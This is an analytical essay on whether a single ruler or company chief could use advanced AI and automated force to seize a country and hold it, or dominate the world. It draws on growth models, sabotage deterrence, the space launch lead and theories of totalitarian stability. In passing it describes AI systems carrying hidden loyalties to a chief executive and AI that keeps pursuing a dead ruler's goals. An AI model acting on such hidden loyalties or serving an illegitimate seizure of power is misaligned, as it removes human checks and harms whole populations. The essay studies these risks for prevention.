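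Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while others only have to imitate it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Among his examples from AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build. A foreign buyer can take a robot apart, and a foreign company that pays for access to an AI model can train its own model on the answers. If copying let the rest of the world grow as fast as the leader, the shares in the example would stay at 60 and 40 for ever.

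Ordinary business would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems to foreign manufacturers. In Germany, for example, workers would follow the AI's instructions to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation there. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose most of their foreign revenue, perhaps to Chinese rivals.

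When Britain was the leading industrial country, it tried to prevent copying by banning skilled textile workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 despite the ban, and built a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island. By the 1880s the American economy was larger than Britain's. A ruler with modern surveillance could guard his engineers more closely than British customs officers guarded textile workers, but he would also have to stop people from sending stolen files over a network.

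Davidson's last objection is about trust. Suppose a hundred people each control an equal part of the world economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country faces the problem much less because its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away.

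### What a coup would change

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He doubts that today's United States would make that effort, because its companies compete for foreign customers and many Americans would dislike making everyone poorer, including themselves, to dominate other democracies.

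A small group that had seized power would have fewer of these scruples. Its members would probably want power for its own sake, so they might explicitly aim to outgrow the rest of the world. If obedient AI ran the ministries and much of the economy, they could also block every sale that leaked technology, since no company would lobby against them and no civil servant would ignore violations. Both reasons apply even more strongly to a sole ruler.

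The country could also lose its allies after a coup. In the scenario Davidson thinks most likely, the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. If Washington became a dictatorship, Europe and Japan would have good reason to trade with each other and exclude it, and the ruler would need his own country to produce more than half of world output by itself. He might keep some allies through threats or favours, but they would know that supplying him with chip machinery was helping him to stop needing them.

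A company's chief executive might try the same thing. Davidson thinks this less likely, because the company would have to build up more machinery and buildings than the rest of the world owns, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If a company had $1 trillion of such equipment and could double it every month, it would pass that total in nine months. If the equipment doubled once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI matched human abilities, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that he found faster doubling more plausible than before, since the AI at that point might be much better than human. A ruler who started with a whole country's factories would need fewer doublings but face the same physical limits.

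### When does an early lead last?

Davidson's argument depends on size, while *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines what happens to a technological lead over time. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models two blocs, a leader and a follower. His model tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it.

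In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment moves quickly. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both in logarithms, so that a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once any initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

A negative λ means copying and saturation close the gap. β measures how much a country learns from using its AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use. The lead grows if λx + λz is positive, or if β times ρ is greater than λx times λz.

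Suppose, for illustration, that both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, and the lead fades. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income would have about 1.4 times the follower's income after seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. The same leader would have four times the follower's income after seven years and 16 times after 14. So a lead can grow even when rivals copy constantly, if learning from use is faster.

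Hardware is the other main way a lead can grow. If chips and power stations limit how much AI a country can use, the richer bloc can spend its extra income on more of them, use more AI, learn more and earn more again. A shortage of chips slows both blocs, but it can protect the lead of the one that can afford to build more.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, each run covering 20 years and giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about a fifth of the runs the blocs converged. In 2,024 of them, about half, the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's. The rest diverged more slowly, ending on average with the leader only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Longer head starts made the hundredfold gap more common. With fast investment, it appeared in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent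 of those with a two-year head start.

These percentages depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma allowed. He drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five-eighths of the runs better AI directly sped up the development of better AI. Those roughly 2,500 runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes. Nearly four in five of them reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 20 of the other runs. For anyone who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly, one in 20 is therefore the relevant figure, rather than the overall percentage.

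Sytsma's results also don't independently confirm Davidson's, because Sytsma set his upper limit of 0.5 by starting from a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson of how much faster AI software would improve once AI did the research. He then assumed that half of that progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of rivals' reach, though nobody has measured either fraction.

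The model leaves out alliances and all trade between the blocs except flows of capital. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and always does what its operators want. It measures income per head, so if the follower had four times the leader's population, a hundredfold gap per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output.

Sytsma says that an economic lead of this kind is not the same as the power to coerce other states. The United States has an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet it has not been able to remove Kim Jong Un. The ruler of the leading country might become too rich to sanction and still be unable to coerce a poor state with a few dozen nuclear warheads.

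Sytsma's findings on timing matter more to governments that want to stop such a ruler. He tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of two policies combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware. At medium strength, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. Even when the follower applied the strongest version early, it prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the runs with self-improving AI. To use this policy against the leading AI country, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to act together while the ruler's lead still looked modest.

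### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma considers whether other countries would use force to keep the leading country from pulling too far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that they would. The paper defends a proposal that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

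Hendrycks and his colleagues describe an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a rival is about to build AI far beyond human ability, a government has to worry that the rival will lose control of it, or will keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either would threaten the government's survival, so it will act before the rival succeeds. It could secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, physically damage the data centres. If every major power knows that the others would do this, none will try for a monopoly.

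*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examined the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr has since repeated its criticisms in his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached very advanced AI before anyone struck could also use it to prevent the strike. Each side would watch the other obsessively, producing what the 2025 paper called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

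Hundreds of targets are a bigger obstacle to bombing than to secret sabotage, which needs only one way in. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges by 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Such sabotage can cause delay, but a ruler whose state was growing quickly would make up the loss and watch for the next attack.

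Bombing would delay a ruler for longer, if anyone could carry it out. A ruler who lost nine-tenths of his computing power and could double the rest every year would need just over three years to recover. A rival only a year behind would overtake him.

Sabotage also requires a government to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to see one another's progress than the proposal assumes. A government could hide a model for longer than Anthropic held back Mythos. Sytsma's results make the problem worse, because by the time the gap was large enough for everyone to see, it would usually be too late to close it.

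A coup might make it easier for foreign governments to decide whether to act. They can argue for years about whether a model has passed some threshold, but they would notice if a president stopped obeying the courts and put robots on the streets, and that would be a clearer reason to act than any test score. The warning would come late, though, if the ruler had waited until his AI was far ahead, and a chief executive who ruled through hidden loyalties in other people's AI systems might give no warning at all.

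A ruler who governed through machines would also have more to lose from an attack on data centres than an elected government would. The same computers might run both his research and his police, and if an attack stopped them, people at home might get their first chance to move against him. The threat of an attack would therefore be stronger, but carrying it out would be more dangerous, because he would see it as an attempt to end his rule. If he had taken over the United States or China, he could retaliate with a large nuclear arsenal. A prime minister in London or Tokyo would have to decide whether slowing him down was worth that risk.

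Mazarr would rather have the great powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He wants them to watch one another closely, keep investing so that nobody falls far behind, and above all make their societies harder to damage. He points out that sabotage deterrence depends on each side being ready to strike first, whereas the nuclear peace depended on each side being sure it could retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever speed it arrives at, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

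Mazarr's plan fits his forecast that very advanced AI will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and take years to turn into factories and weapons. If he is right, no single moment would give anyone complete dominance, and a ruler of the leading country would still face strong foreign powers. If he is wrong and AI research speeds up sharply, his plan leaves rivals with few ways to stop the leader. It could even help a usurper, because Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure against attack, and someone who later took over the government would inherit that protection.

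### The American lead in space

The United States already has a much larger lead in space launch than in AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly* (2026), SpaceX said in its share prospectus that it had launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, and it launched over 2,200 tons in 2025. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) puts the company's share of all payload at nearly 80 per cent and its share of launches from the United States at 94 per cent.

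Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* (2026), which looked ahead to an American share of about 99 per cent, also discussed whether America could use such a lead to "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space altogether.

To go from 80 to 99 per cent, the leader would have to go from launching four times as much as everyone else combined to launching 99 times as much. If rivals' tonnage stayed the same, SpaceX would have to launch about 25 times its present tonnage, or some 55,000 tons a year. That is about 550 flights of a rocket carrying 100 tons, roughly what SpaceX hopes Starship will carry. The company has launched its smaller Falcon rockets more than 150 times in a year, so 550 flights is conceivable, but it would need about 1,650 if rivals tripled their tonnage.

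Rivals will probably try to catch up with the leading country. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* notes that China has shown it can and will spend enough to create competitors to the American leaders. *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* (Abramson, Blanc and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese investment is already eroding the American military advantage in space.

A ruler with a large lead in space launches could weaken other countries' nuclear deterrents by deploying a large fleet of interceptors. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) describes these as satellites that ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' rockets are still burning.

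He could also claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever built solar collectors across the solar system could have vastly more power than every country on the ground. Forethought treats this as a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Otherwise, the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up. If he had claimed most of the available energy by then, matching his technology would not help them. Davidson isn't sure that a lead on Earth would grow in space, since a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the resources there. But being first could bring extra advantages, such as the best orbits, more practice, and the use of materials already in space.

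The podcast also covered whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and there is some reason to worry that China will. Ferguson (2026), in the opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year, while the Pentagon planned last December for 300,000 by 2027. He thinks AI strongly favours major powers over small ones, but he sees China as the most obvious winner because it dominates drone manufacturing and is close to parity in AI. He also thinks open AI models, drone designs and processors have already spread too widely for anyone to control. If he is right, the country with the best AI may not have the most machines, and the leader Davidson describes needs both.

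SpaceX is a private company, so a president who wanted to use its lead would need its owner to cooperate or would have to take the company from him. An owner who wanted power for himself would start with a company no government could quickly replace. The economic route is attractive because it requires no aggression, but either man would find it hard to keep rivals out of orbit peacefully. To keep China out, he would have to stop the next Chinese rocket, and China could treat that as an act of war.

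## Does one-person control need a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI or only a national one?

Someone who only wants to rule his own country might need only a national monopoly, meaning sole control of advanced AI, or of the force it runs, inside that country. A worldwide monopoly would extend that control to every country. Few would-be sole rulers will ever lead the world in AI. The president of a middling country can't outgrow the United States or stop China from launching rockets into orbit, but he may not need to. How much of a monopoly he needs depends on how long he wants to rule, and on whether he is trying to monopolise AI models, the chips they run on or armed machines.

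### Models, chips and armed machines

Seizing a state is the part of one-person control that least requires a monopoly on advanced AI. A plotter needs more armed force than anyone else at a few places in the capital for a few days, and the rest of the army must stand aside. Sole use of the best models would help him plan the coup or hack the army's drones, but coups have often succeeded without any AI. Foreign governments with better models would seldom have time to interfere. But Russian-led troops reached Kazakhstan a day after its president appealed for them in 2022, so a plotter would want to capture anyone who could make such an appeal.

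To hold the state for ten years, he has to be the only person in the country who commands large numbers of armed machines. He can't monopolise models, because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight one, but he can have far more chips than his opponents. In the earlier example he had 2,000 and the rebels had 20. He is still vulnerable to software from abroad. A foreign intelligence service could give the rebels access to a better model than his over a satellite link, or use that model to break into his drones. His monopoly on force would then last only as long as his networks kept foreign intruders out.

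Ruling indefinitely is much harder. Over fifty or a hundred years, foreign weapons improve, a friendly supplier gets a new government, and hidden missile launchers may become easy targets. The ruler would be safe only if outsiders could never remove him or never wanted to. If he couldn't count on their goodwill, he would have to control enough of the world's chips or armed force to stop them from catching up. The best models would not be enough, since rivals could copy them or build their own.

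### The case that only worldwide control can last

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that rival states are the main obstacle to a permanent dictatorship. He was writing about totalitarian regimes, which try to change how people think and behave as well as rule them. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan argued that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. A sole ruler with no wish to remake his subjects could therefore be much less violent than Stalin, and might alarm other governments less.

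Caplan began by noting that the worst regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

Extracts from a draft of the chapter, on the blog Econlib (2005), explain why Caplan thought free countries made succession difficult. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. But if it shuts its future leaders off from the outside world, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. Officials who study foreign science and industry also learn that people abroad live better, and some lose faith in the system. If there were no free countries, the regime could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind. According to an early edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable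 totalitarianism*, Caplan thought the regime would be far more stable under a single totalitarian world government, or in a world where every government was totalitarian.

Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if it fell to one.

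Much of the 250-fold gap between those odds follows from what Caplan was estimating, so it doesn't show how much safer rival states make us. A world government can hardly emerge while there are as many countries as there are now, and a dictatorship that held one country for a thousand years would not count in his estimate. So we can't use his numbers to judge how long a ruler with a national monopoly would last.

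The legal scholar Ilya Somin draws on Caplan in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes that freer rivals have historically been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes, because they can overthrow such regimes, as they did Nazi Germany, or set an example that makes their subjects restless, as the West did for eastern Europe. He also values rivals as places people can flee to. In an ordinary dictatorship, people who leave take their labour and taxes with them, which gives the ruler some reason to treat them better. A ruler served by machines would lose very little when people left. Those who escaped would still be free, though, whereas under a worldwide dictatorship nobody could escape.

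80,000 Hours thinks AI could help a ruler overcome three obstacles that have limited totalitarian rule: foreign competition, internal resistance and succession. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would suppress resistance. Dictators have mostly tried to put off succession by living longer. Kim Il-sung had blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. An AI system could instead keep pursuing the ruler's goals after his death, because it could have many copies, use software to correct errors, and move to new hardware when the old wore out.

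If AI did solve the problems of resistance and succession, foreign states would be the last obstacle to permanent control. Forethought reaches this conclusion in a footnote to its coup report. Leaders who dominated the whole world could make their control permanent, but outsiders could stop leaders who held only one state from doing so.

### The case that a national monopoly is enough

A ruler needs machines that can defeat his own citizens, even if they are far worse than the best in the world. The Kims have held North Korea for 78 years with technology well behind that of their enemies. Outsiders may be able to prevent a permanent dictatorship in one country and still decide it isn't worth the effort.

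The totalitarian regimes that lost power in war did much to provoke those wars. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and all four had attacked other countries first. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and no foreign army intervened to stop the killing. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978, after the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly raided Vietnamese villages. The UN General Assembly then called for foreign troops to leave, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's UN seat for years. If they had killed only their own people, they might have ruled for much longer.

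Stalin and Mao both died in power, and their regimes softened because their successors changed course. Caplan's explanation depends on officials who can compare their country with others. In a fully automated state, AI systems could study foreign technology without envying foreigners, and the ruler's successor might be one of those systems. Foreign examples could still influence the engineers while the ruler needed them, but after that nobody influenced by those examples would have any power. AI therefore weakens Caplan's argument about foreign examples but doesn't affect his argument about war.

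80,000 Hours currently describes a scenario called "One country is lost", in which a totalitarian government uses AI and surveillance to entrench itself in one large country, with technology it has bought, copied, stolen or reinvented. 80,000 Hours thinks entrenchment in one of the most powerful countries may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

But 80,000 Hours' estimate of the overall risk seems to leave this scenario out. Over roughly the next century, it gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Together these multiply to about 0.3 per cent. A ruler who succeeded without such an advantage would not count. If his chance of success were 20 per cent, an invented figure, the total would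 be 1.25 per cent. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of its numbers, and chose a low one for the last step partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The two sides disagree about whether the world would resist a ruler who stayed at home.

Foreign governments might also promise not to resist. Forethought's footnote mentions non-interference treaties that could be permanent. Governments afraid of a war fought with advanced AI might sign such a treaty, and might build AI systems to enforce it. A sole ruler who signed in time would get the same protection from foreign governments as a worldwide monopoly would give, without having to conquer anyone.

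George Orwell imagined something similar in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three totalitarian super-states have self-sufficient economies and no two of them together could conquer the third. Their citizens almost never meet a foreigner. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 4*, a commentary on the novel, calls the military stalemate plausible. But the novel is fiction, and the forum post *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* warns against assuming that dictatorship is the natural state of things without better evidence. The stalemate also depends on no state ever pulling ahead in weapons, which is a lot to expect if AI speeds up research.

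### A small state with a head start

In the last section, Davidson concluded that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. One critic replied that a small state could do it too if it had a sizeable head start once AI was improving itself, and if nobody could attack it or impose a very strong embargo on it. The critic thought a lead of years would certainly be enough and a lead of months might be.

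The critic supposes that AI makes one country's research a hundred times faster, so that a six-month lead is worth fifty years of progress at the old pace. Foreign engineers could buy the country's products and take them apart, but they would still work at human speed, and whatever they copied would be out of date. Spies would have little to steal, because the important knowledge would be in AI systems and no human employee would have it.

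Davidson answered that foreigners could use AI to copy too, and that the owners of essential machinery could bargain. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the country in second place. The critic thought a superhuman AI could hack ASML, buy it, or lure away its suppliers. Davidson accepted that a country could outgrow the rest if it owned more than half of the world's useful machinery within about six months, but he was less confident that factories could multiply that fast.

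The critic used Israel as his example, but the United States might have more than ten times as much computing power, and he recognized that it would then catch up quickly. He changed the example to assume a lead that more computing power could not close in six months, which few small countries are likely to get.

If one person used advanced AI to control a small country, what happened next would depend on outside checks. Mazarr thinks neither America nor China could destroy the hundreds of sites in the other's territory. A small country's few data centres would be much easier to bomb or sabotage, although a nuclear arsenal would make an attack much riskier. An embargo would be harder to organise, because every government that joined would have to give up the new medicines and software the country was selling in return for minerals and machines, while the benefits of stopping the ruler would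 go to everyone. The ruler would need other countries to keep trading for only a few months.

### Three rulers and the checks they face

The rulers compared here have all taken power and run their countries largely through automated force. They differ in how much they can make for themselves.

| Ruler | What he can't replace | Check most likely to bind him | How he might escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
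| Buys his systems abroad | New machines, software updates, hosted models | His supplier, who can stop deliveries or perhaps switch the systems off | Several suppliers who distrust each other, large stocks, an open-weight backup |
| Rules a middle power with some industry | Advanced chips, and often batteries and magnets | An embargo that includes China | One willing seller, or a low enough rate of losses |
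| Rules the leading AI state | Foreign chip-making machinery, until his industry can do without it | Rival AI companies, courts and armed forces at home, if they act before his control is complete | Merging the companies, or gaining lawful command of all the machines |

The first ruler can't have even a full national monopoly, because his supplier shares control of his force. He may still last for decades if the supplier is content, but his survival depends on the supplier's interests, as Lukashenko's has depended on Moscow's. A nuclear second-strike capability would not help him, because he can't credibly threaten nuclear war to stop a software update.

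A middle power such as Turkey exports armed drones but imports its advanced chips. A ruler there with only a national monopoly on advanced AI could probably hold on for a decade, since in the earlier example an embargo took about 19 years to disable a force that saw little fighting. Other governments are still more likely to impose an embargo than to invade, because they lose no soldiers and can keep it up for longer. If the ruler threatened neighbouring countries, invasion would become more likely unless he had nuclear weapons.

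Only the ruler of the leading AI state could realistically try for a worldwide monopoly. He would be in the most danger before his control was complete, when companies a few months behind him would have models nearly as good as his and officials could still refuse orders. Foreign governments could withhold chip machinery, but they would have to agree to do so while his lead was still modest. If he overcame these obstacles and his rivals' nuclear weapons still worked, he would be secure at home but unable to dictate to other nuclear powers, and he might be satisfied with that.

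### How small yearly risks add up

If a ruler has the same chance p of losing power each year, his chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)^t. The table shows this chance for four values of p.

| Yearly chance of removal | Still in power after 10 years | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
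| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

With a 5 per cent yearly risk, half of all rulers would be gone in about 13.5 years. This is close to the 14-year median that Geddes and her colleagues found for autocratic regimes, so 5 per cent is a fair starting point for a regime that still relies on people. No ruler lives long enough for the longer periods to apply, so they can only describe a regime, or an AI system that governs after the ruler's death.

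Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler faces a 5 per cent risk of losing power each year, with 4 points coming from his own soldiers, officials and citizens and 1 point from foreigners. A national monopoly would cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent and raise his chance of lasting ten years from 60 to 90 per cent. If he then gained a worldwide monopoly, leaving only a 0.1 per cent risk from accidents and breakdowns, his chance would rise to 99 per cent. On these figures, a ruler who thinks in decades would have little reason to seek worldwide control.

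Over a century the same step would raise his chance from 37 to 90 per cent, and over a thousand years from almost nothing to 37 per cent. So Caplan, who asked about a thousand years, and a political scientist who studies how dictators survive their first decade could both be right. A regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, and no government that still had capable enemies could count on a risk that low.

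The formula assumes that we know the risk. Suppose instead that half of all automated rulers face a yearly risk of 5 per cent and half face 0.5 per cent, and we cannot tell which are which. After a century, about 31 per cent would still be in power, almost all from the lower-risk half. If every ruler faced the average risk of 2.75 per cent, only about 6 per cent would remain. Doubt about how well outside checks work is therefore a reason to worry more about very long dictatorships, because the dictatorships that last will be those on which the checks worked worst.

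### A world government as the remedy

A world authority might remove dictators who rule through automated force if separate states are too slow or too selfish to do so. It would need to inspect every large data centre, shut down chips remotely, and have enough force to defeat any country. 80,000 Hours suggests that shared institutions could monitor where companies and governments develop advanced AI, and could use remote shutdown to stop rogue states and dictators. It also warns that totalitarian leaders could capture such institutions.

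Caplan considers world government the most serious political danger. He notes that fascists and communists both told people that a grave threat demanded great sacrifices, and he worries that fear of catastrophe could justify a world government in the same way. In a passage he reposted on Econlib (2008), he asks those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". A world authority would end the outside checks that limit every ruler today. Anyone who took it over would inherit a worldwide monopoly that they could never have built themselves.

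Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, its chance of becoming one would be 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent he gives, which is its chance of remaining democratic. The example therefore supports his argument more strongly than he thought. But the 1 per cent is only an illustration, and not every dictatorship is totalitarian. He guesses that, once a world government exists, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is "far less than 50 percent".

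He also expects a world government to be more fragile than the sturdiest democracies, because most of its citizens would have little or no experience of living under democracy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, cites a survey consistent with this. Across 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a shared AI project.

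The note also raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Other countries could prevent this by demanding a copy of the model and threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making. The note still favours a project run by several democracies over one run by a single government, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. According to the note, though, a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more power and fewer potential enemies.

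Members would therefore have to restrain one another, and the note proposes rules for this. The founding agreement would expire after some years, as the one for the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and members would have to renegotiate it. Each country's voting power would be fixed, since otherwise a member could gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the benefits and believable promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty. These promises would make a frightened government less likely to attack the project, but they would also protect any sole ruler of an outside country, much as a non-interference treaty would.

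80,000 Hours thinks Caplan's 5 per cent estimate is much too high, since most long dictatorships would not be perpetual. It believes some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, but it doesn't know how to weigh the two dangers against each other. Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

Somin prefers agreements among a few major powers, which have fewer members to persuade and leave every member independent. He points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced pollution that damaged the ozone layer. A similar agreement on automated force might bind the countries that make advanced chips, lithography machines, motors and magnets to stop supplying anyone who used armed machines to overthrow a government. If one of those countries fell to such a ruler, the others would still control supplies the ruler needed. China would have to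 sign, because it makes most of the motors and magnets. Its leaders would want to know who would decide which governments counted as overthrown.
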